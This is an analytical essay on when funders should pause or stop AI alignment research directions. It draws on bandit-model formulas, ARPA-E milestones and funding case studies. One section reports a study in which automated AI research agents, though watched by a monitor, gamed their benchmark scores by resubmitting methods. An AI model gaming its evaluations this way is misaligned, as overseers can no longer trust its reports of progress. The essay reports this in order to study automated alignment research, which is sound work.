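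If many directions stalled for lack of labour, they should start to progress now, at least where a computer can check the results. This has happened in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported, AI settled two other famous questions in late 2026.

One example is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, cannot be solved in less than exponential time. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a proof checked in Lean. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after a Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so the answer was within human understanding.

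The other question was how fast the work of multiplying two large matrices must grow with their size. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, the number of operations grows roughly as *n* raised to some exponent. Decades of work had lowered the known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes what happened next. In October, OpenAI published a method that lowers the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, and outside researchers have since proved this independently. In November, the company released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, with the exponent checked in Lean. Lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 had been possible all along, though nobody had found a way, while reaching 2 was impossible. Researchers could not have located that limit from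 the failed attempts alone.

These results make past failures on precisely stated problems weaker evidence of intractability. If human theorists have been stuck for ten years on a conjecture that a computer could check, a funder should be less pessimistic about the next two years than that record suggests. This may help some alignment theory, such as the Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle, which is close to the sort of claim an AI mathematician could attack. Mechanistic anomaly detection is not at that stage because it still lacks a precise conjecture. Some precise problems, such as P versus NP, were also still open in early December 2026.

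### The automated alignment study

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could make progress on alignment. It covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and obeying jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared their results. Each trial took about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

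A separate program scored every method on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected any that made the model noticeably less capable. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

They also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, allowing each up to eight hours. The researchers covered seven of the ten failures, and on every one the agents overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. But the agents cost about $4 an hour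 to run, compared with $150 for a researcher, so a funder can afford many failed attempts if there is a reliable way to pick out the successes.

Directions that were tried too early are much harder to identify when there is no benchmark. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had given confident ratings. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' ratings on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human expert.

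Neither figure is precise. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. The 77% comes from comparing scores that different people gave to each proposal, and agreement rose to 83% when the same person had rated both. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs that addressed different research questions. General progress in models has not closed it so far. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general benchmarks but scored near chance in the original study. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

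### Why success may not carry over

A proof checker rejects a wrong proof however persuasive it is, but no comparable tool exists for checking an argument that a model is honest, or that a training method will still work on a much more capable system. Researchers can use benchmarks for known failures, but Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmarks, so agents have nothing to optimise. They list eliciting latent knowledge and scalable oversight among the tasks that are hard to supervise for this reason.

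Automated researchers can also cheat. Even with a monitor reading their code, the agents cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, usually by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Automatic scoring made this fairly easy to catch. When people have to judge the results, they may miss bad work, and a funder could mistake a large volume of it for progress.

Some experiments are slow no matter who runs them. Thirty-minute trials work for failures that show up in short conversations, but other failures may appear only after an AI has worked alone for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

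One possible way round this is to have automated researchers work on evaluation itself. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that they could do a huge amount of experimental work on it, including work on scalable oversight and ways of detecting models that scheme. Better evaluation would then make more of alignment research safe to automate. This seems the most promising use of automated researchers, who might build on early work such as the debate training experiment. Somebody would still have to establish that a method which works on checkable questions also works on questions that can't be checked.

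### Pausing instead of abandoning

If a direction passes the test for prematurity, a funder can pause it on a stated condition instead of abandoning it. The funder writes down what would restart the work and makes somebody responsible for checking. For example, after GPT-4 performed poorly in 2023, a funder could have decided to repeat the experiment with each major new model and to restart the work if debate beat consultancy by five points. The results from February 2024 would have met that condition, but nobody would have had a reason to check for them if the funder had simply abandoned debate.

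The condition should also specify when the pause becomes a closure. If the tool arrives and the promised result doesn't, the researchers should have to make a fresh case for the direction before naming another missing tool. The odds fall quickly when a direction needs several tools. If it needs three, and each independently has a 50% chance of arriving in time, the chance of getting all three is 12.5%, and the method might still not work.

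One drawback of pausing is lost expertise. Samuel Bowman co-authored all four reading-comprehension studies, from the null results of 2022 to the positive ones of 2024. Somebody new could have read the papers but would have had to relearn why the early designs failed. Paying one or two people to keep up with the problem and keep its data and code usable is cheap compared with rebuilding a team.

Pausing a direction completely can also leave too little time for work that can't be sped up by adding people. Suppose very capable AI is eight years away, the missing tool will take four years to arrive, and the direction then needs five years of work in which each step depends on the one before. If everyone waits for the tool, the work will finish a year too late, however many people join at the end. If two of those five years don't depend on the tool, a small team can do that part during the wait,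 and the work will finish in year seven. Debate benefited from something like this, since theorists improved its protocols while models were not yet capable enough.

Waiting is more attractive for work a computer can check, because AI agents may soon do in days what would take a team months today. Agents help much less with slow experiments or with deciding which questions to ask. During a pause, a small team may be most useful if it turns a vague problem into conjectures and tests that agents can work on later. Leaving everything to future AI is riskier, because the systems able to do the hardest alignment research may be the ones that need aligning, and the research would be needed by the time they exist.

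## Calculating the point at which to stop

A direction that will probably fail can still be worth another year of work if success would be valuable enough. To decide when to stop, a funder needs to know how likely success is, what it would be worth, and what the work costs. With these figures, the funder can calculate the stopping point before the work begins.

### The formula

Suppose a direction produces a one-time value *V* when it succeeds, and the work then ends. Each researcher-year costs *c*, which includes salaries, computing and the value of what the same people would have achieved on the best alternative. As in the constant-rate model, λ is the chance of success per researcher-year if the direction can work, and *p* is the funder's current probability that it can.

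One more researcher-year then produces an expected value of about *p*λ*V*, and it is worth paying for if that exceeds *c*. Each failure lowers *p* and leaves everything else unchanged, so once a researcher-year is not worth its cost, no later one will be either. The funder should stop when *p* has fallen to:

*p*\* = *c* ÷ (λ*V*)

After *T* failed researcher-years, the odds that the direction can work are the starting odds multiplied by e^(−λ*T*). If *p*₀ is the starting probability, the effort needed to bring it down to *p*\* is:

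*T* = (1 ÷ λ) × ln[(*p*₀ ÷ (1 − *p*₀)) × ((1 − *p*\*) ÷ *p*\*)]

If *p*\* is above *p*₀, the work is not worth starting.

If a funder starts at even odds, pays $0.3 million per researcher-year, values success at $100 million and thinks λ is 2%, then *p*\* is 0.3 ÷ (0.02 × 100), or 15%. *T* is then about 87 researcher-years, or ten people working for almost nine years.

A funder who follows this plan has a 41% chance of success and spends 64 researcher-years on average, because the work may succeed and end early. The expected gain is about $22 million after costs. If the direction can work, there is an 18% chance that the funder will abandon it, but reducing that chance further would cost more than it is worth.

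### Why no single number fits every direction

The table gives the stopping point in researcher-years for other values of λ and *V*, with the same cost and even starting odds.

| Success rate (λ) | *V* = $100 million | *V* = $1 billion | *V* = $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21 | 33 | 44 |
| 2% | 87 | 209 | 325 |
| 0.2% | Don't start | 867 | 2,092 |
| 0.02% | Don't start | Don't start | 8,673 |

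The largest figure is more than twice the whole AI safety field's effort since 2010. A rule such as "give up after 100 researcher-years" would end work on some of these directions far too early and on others far too late.

The stopping point usually depends most on the success rate. At a rate of 2%, making success ten times as valuable delays the stopping point by only about 115 researcher-years. If success is worth $1 billion, cutting the rate from 2% to 0.2% delays it by 658 researcher-years, because each failure becomes much weaker evidence that the direction is intractable. If success is worth $100 million, the same cut makes the direction not worth starting. The starting probability has a smaller effect. In the original example, raising it from 50% to 75% moves the stopping point from 87 to 142 researcher-years, and lowering it to 25% moves the stopping point to 32.

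Even if solving alignment is worth $1 trillion, the stopping point for a direction with a known rate of 2% is only 555 researcher-years. If a solution is worth that much, work on rival directions is probably worth more too, which raises *c*. If *V* and *c* both rise tenfold, the stopping point returns to 87 researcher-years.

The result depends only on the ratio of *V* to *c*, so a funder doesn't need to put a dollar value on preventing a catastrophe. They only need to judge how many researcher-years of the next-best work a solution would be worth, which is 333 in the original example.

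### Breakthrough bandits

Economists call this kind of decision a bandit problem, after a gambler's repeated choice between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with uncertain payoffs. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies the version in which a risky option either pays out at random times or never pays, while a safe option pays a known amount. Its expression for the total effort before stopping has the same form as the formula for *T*.

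In their model, the first success also proves that the risky option works, and the option continues to produce returns afterwards. *V* therefore has to include the value of whatever a breakthrough makes possible later. Suppose a first result is worth $20 million by itself and leads to $80 million of further gains. A funder who counted only the $20 million would calculate a *p*\* of 75% and never begin.

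Keller and colleagues also show that the total effort before stopping doesn't depend on the pace of work. Five people could put in the 87 researcher-years over about 17 years, or 30 people could do it in about three. This holds only if effort adds up across people and there is no deadline.

A funder can also reduce a team gradually. Hu and Zou (2024), in *Optimal Allocation Strategies in a Discrete-Time Exponential Bandit Problem*, assume that extra time brings diminishing returns within each period, and find that the best plan never stops work completely. In one of their examples, a researcher who must work either full time or not at all works for ten periods and then quits. A researcher who can divide their time starts at 80%, is down to 56% in period 12, and spends less than 0.2% by period 19. The gradual plan is worth only 0.4% more, so stopping all at once loses very little value in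 this example, and it is much easier to manage.

A stronger argument for continuing is that researchers can improve a bad approach while they test it. *Exploration, Exploitation, Amelioration* (Kudinova, 2023) adds this possibility and finds that never quitting can be the best policy. Suppose λ is 2% and each researcher-year also has a 0.4% chance of turning an unworkable approach into a workable one, at no extra cost. The probability that the approach works then falls towards 0.4 ÷ 2, or 20%, and never reaches the stopping point of 15%. A team that makes this argument should be able to list the faults it has already found and fixed.

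### Choosing among several directions

Most funders can choose among several directions. The Gittins index gives each one a score that depends only on that direction, and John Gittins proved that, under certain conditions, the best plan is always to work on the one with the highest score. Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* explains the index as a fair charge, which is the most a gambler would pay per period to keep playing one machine, with the right to quit at any time.

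In the breakthrough model, the index before costs is *p*λ*V*, because a direction's prospects only get worse until it succeeds. In the original example, the index starts at $1 million per researcher-year and falls to $0.3 million at the stopping point, where it equals the cost.

Suppose a second direction addresses the same problem and has the same success rate, but only a 30% chance of being workable. The funder should put 42 researcher-years into the first direction, by which time its probability has also fallen to 30%. They should then divide the effort equally until both reach 15%, after 131 researcher-years in total. The first direction loses half its researchers long before it reaches its stopping point. For this calculation, *c* should leave out the value of the second direction, so that the funder doesn't count it twice.

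A research direction should score higher than its average prospects if it can produce encouraging results before it succeeds. In one of Weber's examples, a doctor should try a drug with a short record before one with a longer record and a slightly higher estimated success rate, because the doctor can keep using the less familiar drug if it turns out to be good.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, considered projects that each cost a known amount to complete and then reveal what they are worth. The researcher can use only the best result. Each project gets a "reservation price" *z*, which is the value the researcher would already need to have in hand for the project to be only just worth trying. Without discounting, it solves:

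cost of the project = expected amount by which its result exceeds *z*, counting any shortfall as zero

The rule is to try the project with the highest reservation price first, and to stop when the best result so far is above the reservation price of every project left. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) treats this as a special case of Gittins's rule.

Weitzman's example has two ways of making the same product more cheaply. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the best plan is to try omega first, which is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, nobody needs to pay for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available.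 An option that will probably fail can therefore be a good first choice, but only if there is time to try something else afterwards.

When every project would have the same payoff if it succeeded, Weitzman's rule is to start with the one that has the highest chance of success per dollar. This version of the rule is probably the most useful for a funder comparing several ways to solve one alignment problem.

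Both rules assume that work on one direction reveals nothing about the others. This assumption often fails in alignment because approaches share assumptions, or because nobody knows how hard the underlying problem is, and Wu notes that the standard index results don't apply in that case. Weitzman thought it plausible that a project closely related to the others should be tried earlier, since it teaches the researcher about them, but doubted there was a simple rule. According to Scully and Terenin, index rules often still perform well when they are no longer optimal, including in some searches where the options are correlated. A funder can use them to rank directions roughly, and after each failure should lower the estimated chances of success for related directions before ranking again.

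The cost of maintaining a paused direction can also change the order in which to try directions. *Keeping Your Options Open* (Forand 2015) gives an example with three trials to divide between two projects. A good project succeeds in 40% of trials, and each trial costs 6% of the value of a success. An idle project costs 1.5% per period to maintain. If project A has a 45% chance of being good and project B has 32%, the usual rule is to try A twice and then B. That plan is worth 0.200 of a success, while dropping B immediately is worth 0.201. Trying B once, dropping it if it fails and then turning to A is worth 0.209. It can therefore be worth giving a weak direction one last trial now instead of paying to maintain it for years.

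### Deadlines

Suppose each year brings the same chance that advanced AI arrives and makes a result useless. That chance works like a discount rate, reducing the value of everything that happens later. It doesn't change the stopping point in Forand's model, because the decision to stop depends only on whether the next bit of work is worth the resources it takes today.

A fixed deadline lowers the stopping point, because a result that arrives late leaves developers less time to use it. Suppose *V* falls steadily from $100 million to zero over ten years. A team of ten should then stop after about 4.7 years, or 47 researcher-years instead of 87. A team of 30 should stop after 2.4 years, but by then it will have put in 71 researcher-years. A deadline therefore strengthens the case for a large team, as long as the work can be divided.

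### Partial results and lessons for other directions

Useful by-products reduce the net cost of continuing. If each researcher-year yields $0.1 million of useful tools or data whether or not the direction can work, the net cost falls to $0.2 million and the stopping point moves from 87 to 110. If the by-products appear only when the direction can work, they become less likely as failures accumulate, and the stopping point moves only to 90.

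If the by-products are worth as much as *c*, the funder has no financial reason ever to stop. This condition is hard to meet, because *c* already includes what the researchers would have achieved elsewhere. A funder who thinks a direction meets it should check that the by-products are things other people use, and not just papers.

Knowledge that helps other directions has the same effect as by-products, so $0.1 million worth of it per researcher-year would also move the stopping point to 110. But teams usually learn the most from the first failures. If other teams learn very little from the tenth attempt, this knowledge is a good reason to start a direction but a poor reason to continue it. It can justify a short trial of a direction that would not otherwise be worth starting.

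### When several funders could pay

Everyone benefits from a solution to an alignment problem, whoever paid for it, so each funder would prefer that somebody else pay. Suppose five funders each value success at $100 million. Together they value it at $500 million, so they should continue until the probability of success falls to 3%, after 174 researcher-years. But a funder who counts only their own benefit will stop paying when it falls to 15%. If all five do this, the work ends after 87 researcher-years, as it would with one funder.

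Keller and colleagues prove a similar result for players who learn from each other's experiments. If everyone follows the same strategy, total effort is the same however many players there are. The players also take longer than they should, because each one experiments less as the prospects worsen and waits for the others to act. Players who take turns can do better, and the more equally they share the work, the faster they learn. Das, Klein and Schmid (2019), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, study two players of different ability and again find that total effort is the same in every equilibrium, though the speed varies.

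A funder might continue past their own stopping point if a good result would bring other funders back. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) discusses this "encouragement effect" among players who learn from each other's results. The effect can't occur if a single success settles the question, because the player who continued would then have nothing more to learn from the others. It is more plausible for a research direction that can produce promising but inconclusive results.

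*Efficient Resource Allocation in Discrete-time Breakthrough Bandit Models* (Hu and Zou, 2025) shows that a suitable profit-sharing contract can remove the incentive to wait for others. Alignment funders seldom have profits to divide, but they can share costs. If the five split the cost of every researcher-year equally, each pays $0.06 million for a benefit of $100 million. Each funder's stopping point is then 3%, the same as the joint one.

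### When the inputs are guesses

Weitzman's rule, like the stopping formula, takes the probabilities as given. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) adapts Weitzman's problem to people who lack clear probabilities, which it describes as common when choices are complex and unfamiliar. Alignment funders are usually in this position, but they can still set some limits.

*T* has an upper limit that holds for any success rate. In Hu and Zou's 2024 model, planned effort is greatest at an intermediate rate, because the work isn't worth doing at a very low rate and failure quickly becomes convincing at a very high one. The formula for *T* behaves the same way. For a funder who starts at even odds, *T* is never more than about 0.28 × *V* ÷ *c*, or 93 researcher-years in the original example. Starting at 70% raises the limit to 171. A funder who has no idea what λ is, but is willing to guess *V* ÷ *c*, can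 still calculate the limit. It also holds when the funder gives some weight to many possible rates, as with the heavy-tailed priors discussed earlier, because beyond it another researcher-year isn't worth its cost at any of them.

When λ is uncertain, work should stop once the expected gain, calculated at each possible rate and weighted by that rate's current probability, no longer covers the cost. Averaging the rates first gives the wrong stopping point. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2%, which averages 1.1%. If success is worth $1 billion, using the average gives a stopping point of 325 researcher-years, but the correct one is 521. By then, failure has nearly ruled out the higher rate, but the direction would still be worth pursuing at the lower one. If success is worth $100 million, the average gives 89 researcher-years, but the correct stopping point is 45, because the direction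 would never have been worth pursuing at the lower rate.

It can also help to calculate how valuable success would have to be to justify another researcher-year. With even starting odds and a rate of 2%, success would have to be worth $100 million after 87 failed researcher-years, $500 million after 174 and about $6 billion after 300. A funder may find it easier to reject $6 billion as absurd than to name the right value in advance.

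The same calculation shows whether a better count of past effort is needed. For eliciting latent knowledge, the low and high counts were 17 and 246 researcher-years. With a success rate of 1% and even starting odds, the stopping point is 85 researcher-years if success is worth $100 million. This lies between the two counts, so the decision to continue or stop depends on which is closer to the truth. If success is worth $1 billion, the stopping point is 348 researcher-years, and the calculation favours continuing with either count.

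Moderate errors in the stopping point are not very expensive. In the original example, stopping halfway to the correct point lowers the expected gain from $22 million to $18 million, and continuing to twice that point lowers it to $15 million. A tenfold error in λ or *V* can be much more expensive, because it can lead a funder to start a direction that isn't worth starting or to reject one that is worth hundreds of researcher-years.

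## Setting review rules and holding to them

A funder who has calculated a stopping point still has to act on it, perhaps years later, when the team will have reasons to continue that nobody foresaw. Research managers prepare for this before the work starts by scheduling reviews and writing down what the team should achieve by each one. One of the best-documented examples is ARPA-E, an agency in the US Department of Energy that funds risky energy research, usually in projects of two to three years.

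### Milestones and ratings at ARPA-E

The National Academies' *Overview of ARPA-E* describes how the agency sets milestones. Staff start from the result they hope for and work backwards to a series of pass-or-fail tests, typically beginning early in the second year. Each test must be specific and quantifiable. The target for one solar programme, for example, was modules that captured more than 30% of the sun's energy and cost less than $125 per square metre to make. Research teams tend to propose milestones they expect to meet, so the agency pushes for harder ones.

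After a review, the agency can continue the project, redirect it, pause it until there are more data, or end it. It can also renegotiate a milestone if there is still a clear path to the final goal.

Every quarter, programme directors rate each of their projects green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, or red if it has missed major milestones and may not recover. The National Academies reported in *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* that 55% of quarterly ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. The table shows how ratings changed from one quarter to the next.

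| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of red projects had a better rating three months later. If that rate holds however long a project has been red, only 19% would stay red throughout the following year. A rule that ended every project at its first red rating would therefore have closed many that later improved.

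Some of that improvement may not be real. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the agency's database often missed milestones that staff had only modified. A project can move from red to yellow because the team caught up or because someone lowered the target, and the ratings don't show which.

ARPA-E ended 25 of the 440 projects that the National Academies counted early, or about 6%, and all but three of the 25 had a red rating in their final quarter. But a red rating did not usually lead to termination. About 39% of projects had at least one red quarter. If that share applies to all 440, around 170 projects were red at some point, and the agency ended at most 15% of them early. It had no automatic rule, such as closing a project after two red quarters, partly because a rating can reflect something temporary like a lead researcher's illness.

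Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, report that ARPA-E was more likely to expand projects' budgets and timelines than to cut them. On average, projects gained half a year and $0.2 million, on top of an initial award of $2.3 million. Projects with good ratings were the most likely to get more money, so the expansions don't necessarily show weak discipline. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that the agency changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. They also found that projects that lost time or money produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size. The agency may have correctly identified the weaker projects, or the cuts themselves may have caused some of the shortfall.

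Other figures suggest that ending research for technical reasons is unusual. *ARPA–E, a success by some measures, remains fragile* (Kramer, 2014) reported that ARPA-E had terminated 18 of the 362 projects it had funded, and that many others had changed their objectives. The Advanced Technology Program at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology made 768 awards between 1990 and September 2004, and 77 of the projects ended early. Only about 11 of those (14%) ended for lack of technical progress. More than half ended for business reasons, such as a change in the company's strategy or ownership.

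An alignment funder can copy ARPA-E's pass-or-fail milestones and its range of options after a review. ARPA-E's record is less useful for deciding how often to stop projects, because nobody has compared its projects with similar ones under a stricter rule.

### Work without measurable steps

Azoulay and colleagues warn that this style of management suits only research programmes with quantifiable goals and sub-goals, which let managers track progress. They doubt it would suit the BRAIN Initiative at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which aims to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain.

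Much theoretical alignment work also lacks a numerical measure of progress. A few agendas have one. For example, a funder could ask the Alignment Research Center for a mechanistic method that does at least as well as sampling on small trained networks by a certain date. No similar measure exists for progress on understanding what an agent is. If a funder insists on one anyway, theorists will probably move to questions that have one, and the funder will have caused the streetlighting Wentworth complains about.

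For such work, it makes more sense to fund researchers for longer and have experts judge the results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports biologists in roughly this way. It appoints people rather than approving projects, usually for five years, and lets them change direction freely. The first review is lenient, and the second depends much more on performance. Each scientist submits only five papers for review, and the reviewers must come from outside the institute. Anyone who loses the appointment gets two more years of funding while they look for other support. A standard NIH grant, by contrast, typically lasts three to five years, pays for a specific project and is hard to renew after a failure.

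Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared HHMI scientists with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They estimated that HHMI funding raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also had more failures, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. They published 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age.

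The institute did not choose its scientists at random, so the comparison can't prove that tolerance of failure caused the difference. HHMI scientists may also have had more money, attracted better students, or received more citations because of the institute's prestige. The study measured citations, and a theory of agency could be widely cited without making any AI system safer.

In Manso's model, which is the theory behind the study, a funder who wants people to explore should promise not to drop them after poor early results, even if dropping them would by then be efficient. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished". A funder can make that promise and still have a stopping rule, as long as the rule includes an early period when bad results can't end the work.

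### Stricter criteria at AstraZeneca

Drug companies have a clearer measure of success than most research organisations, because a drug either passes its trials or fails. Between 2005 and 2010, AstraZeneca's research was less productive than the industry average. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) describes how the company reviewed its small-molecule projects from those years and drew up the five criteria of its "5R" framework: the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential.

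The criteria require a team to state in advance why a drug should work and how the team will know whether it does. The "right tissue" criterion, for example, requires evidence that the drug reaches the part of the body where it must act. Pfizer's reviewers lacked such evidence for many of the company's trials.

From 2005 to 2010, 4% of AstraZeneca's drug candidates progressed successfully from the company's decision to develop them to the end of Phase 3, the last stage of trials before approval. From 2012 to 2016, after the company had made the framework central to its research strategy, 19% did. The company also tried to build a culture in which staff looked for reasons a drug might fail.

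This is a large improvement, but the figures come from AstraZeneca's own employees and have no comparison group. The company changed several things at once, after an unusually bad period from which some recovery was likely anyway. Few drugs chosen in 2012 could have finished Phase 3 by 2016, so the later figure probably combines results from different drugs at different stages.

A higher success rate also doesn't always mean more successful drugs, since a company can raise the rate by refusing to try anything difficult. If the stricter criteria had cut the number of candidates by more than 79%, AstraZeneca would have had fewer successes at 19% than at 4%. An alignment funder should watch for the same effect. If every direction passes its reviews, the funder may be choosing easy problems.

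### Why groups continue too long

People often put more into a failing project because they have already put so much into it, a tendency that psychologists call escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked business students to divide research money between two parts of a company, and later told them how their choice had turned out. They gave the most additional money to a part when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. In a 2012 meta-analysis of several decades of such studies, Sleesman and colleagues found that both past spending and personal responsibility for the original decision made people more likely to persist.

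These studies provide the main argument for having someone else conduct the review, though evidence from real research programmes is thinner. ARPA-E offers a partial test because its programme directors serve for about three years, and 70% of projects had at least one change of director. If directors are reluctant to end projects they chose themselves, their successors should end more of them. The National Academies found no link between a change of director and early termination, after allowing for the type of organisation and the project's original size and length. But few projects were terminated, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

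A group can also persist because its doubters leave. *Experimentation in Endogenous Organizations* (Gieczewski and Kosterina, 2023) models an organisation trying a risky policy that may never succeed. Members start with different opinions about its chances, and all become more pessimistic as failures accumulate. Anyone who expects to do better elsewhere leaves, and the median remaining member decides whether to continue.

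Suppose 100 researchers estimate the chance that a direction will work, and their estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Each stays only while their estimate is at least 40%.

| Chance that a workable direction would still have failed | Researchers remaining | Median estimate among them | Estimate of someone who began at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (at the start) | 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 25% | 27 | 61% | 37% |
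| 6% | 9 | 58% | 13% |

Everybody in this example updates correctly, yet the team's median estimate of the direction's chance of success hardly changes. It never falls below 57%, however long the failure continues, because the people who would have lowered it have left. A funder who asks the remaining nine whether to continue will hear that the direction will probably work, even though the typical member of the original team would by now give it a 13% chance.

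Gieczewski and Kosterina show that such an organisation may never stop experimenting. This is more likely if its members are patient, there are enough strong optimists, and the alternatives are attractive enough to draw the doubters away. But a moderate who foresees that the optimists will take over may end the experiment early, while still able to. When membership is fixed, as in the models by Keller and colleagues, groups usually experiment too little.

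One of their examples is Theranos, the blood-testing company, whose board came close to removing its founder early on. She kept control for years because too many of the people who had lost faith in her had already quit. Another is Moderna, which in 2016 had run into technical trouble and was losing senior staff, while those who stayed were devoted to its mission. It later developed one of the first COVID-19 vaccines. The devotion of the people who remain on a team is therefore poor evidence of whether a research direction will succeed, and a funder should give little weight to how confident they are.

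In the model, a publicly traded company avoids the problem because a shrinking group of optimists eventually can't afford to hold all the stock, and pessimists take over. Alignment teams have no shareholders, but a funder can get some of the same benefit by asking everyone for a probability at the start and continuing to ask those who leave. People who leave may have grudges or need to justify their decision, so the funder needs to discount their answers somewhat too.

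### Stopping too soon

Strict reviews can also close directions that would have worked. In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Its reviewers liked two but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance. Capecchi put nearly all the money into the third project anyway and had strong results within four years. When the grant came up for renewal, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

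Capecchi's story is weak evidence of how often reviewers are wrong, because many other researchers may have ignored good advice and failed. Broader evidence does suggest that reviewers are harder on risky work. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the NIH renewed risky grants at markedly lower rates than safer ones, even after controlling for differences between researchers, grants and institutions. The gap was wider in more novel areas and for less experienced researchers.

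Reviewers also disagree a great deal. ARPA-E's outside experts scored proposals from 1 to 5, and for a fifth of the applications, the scores had a standard deviation of more than one point. Programme directors could overrule the experts, and about half of the projects they chose would not have been funded if the agency had picked the highest-scoring proposals. Goldstein and Kearney report in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* that the directors tended to prefer proposals that divided the experts, and that this did not significantly worsen short-term performance.

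Repeated reviews make mistaken closures more likely. Suppose a sound direction has a 10% chance of failing any one annual review through bad luck. If a single failure closes it, it has a 41% chance of closing within five years. If closure takes two failures in a row, the chance is less than 4%, as long as the errors are independent. The two-failure rule also takes longer to close hopeless directions. A direction that fails each review 80% of the time would last 2.8 years on average instead of 1.25. For a small team, avoiding most of the mistaken closures is probably worth the extra year and a half. For a large team facing a close deadline, a second review after six months would be better than waiting a year.

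The loss from closing a direction can also be larger than its budget suggests, because the researchers have to start again somewhere else. Hill, Yin and colleagues analysed millions of papers and patents and reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new work has. They found this "pivot penalty" even when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic drew people into new subjects, so it can't be explained simply by struggling researchers being more likely to move. A funder estimating what the same staff could achieve elsewhere should allow for their inexperience there. Moving them to another approach to the same problem should usually reduce their impact less than moving them to a distant problem.

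Some people think parts of the effective altruism movement, which funds a good deal of alignment research, have become too fond of shutting projects down. *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an anonymous post whose author admits to low certainty, cites the warm reception of a charity's announcement that it was closing. The author worries that a project with a 20% chance of a very large success will usually look like a failure early on, and that praise for quitting will lead people to give up on such projects too soon.

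A commenter who knows the charity incubator AIM well argued that founders still keep weak projects running too long. Out of six new charities, the commenter expected that closing the bottom two after two years and moving their staff and money to the top two would do more good. That is about double AIM's current closure rate. The author answered that moving money is more useful than moving people, since the best charities can already attract excellent staff. A founder may therefore be right to look for other funding even when the original funder is right to withdraw.

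Applause for a closure announcement is weak evidence that closures are too common. People may be praising the announcement's honesty, which is useful to everyone else. The figures from ARPA-E and AIM suggest that most funders still close few of their projects. But the author's arithmetic is sound, and a funder who backs long shots should decide in advance how much early failure to expect.

### A sample rule

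The rule below is for a team of six working on the practical side of eliciting latent knowledge, which is detecting when a language model gives a false answer that its overseers can't check. The stopping formula gives about 17 researcher-years, or just under three years of work for the team, assuming even starting odds, a 10% chance of success per researcher-year and a success worth $20 million.

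The main measure is the detector's AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. In tests by Johnston and colleagues, detectors did much better on one model than on the other, so the rule uses the score on the hardest model. This score is a proxy for the real goal, as in much of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real funder should set them according to how developers would use the detector.

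| Date | What the reviewers check | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The team has filed these criteria, and each member has given a probability of success | Work begins |
| 30 September 2027 | An outside group can run a test on four models, using answers the team has never seen | The team has three months to fix any faults in the test, and low scores have no consequences |
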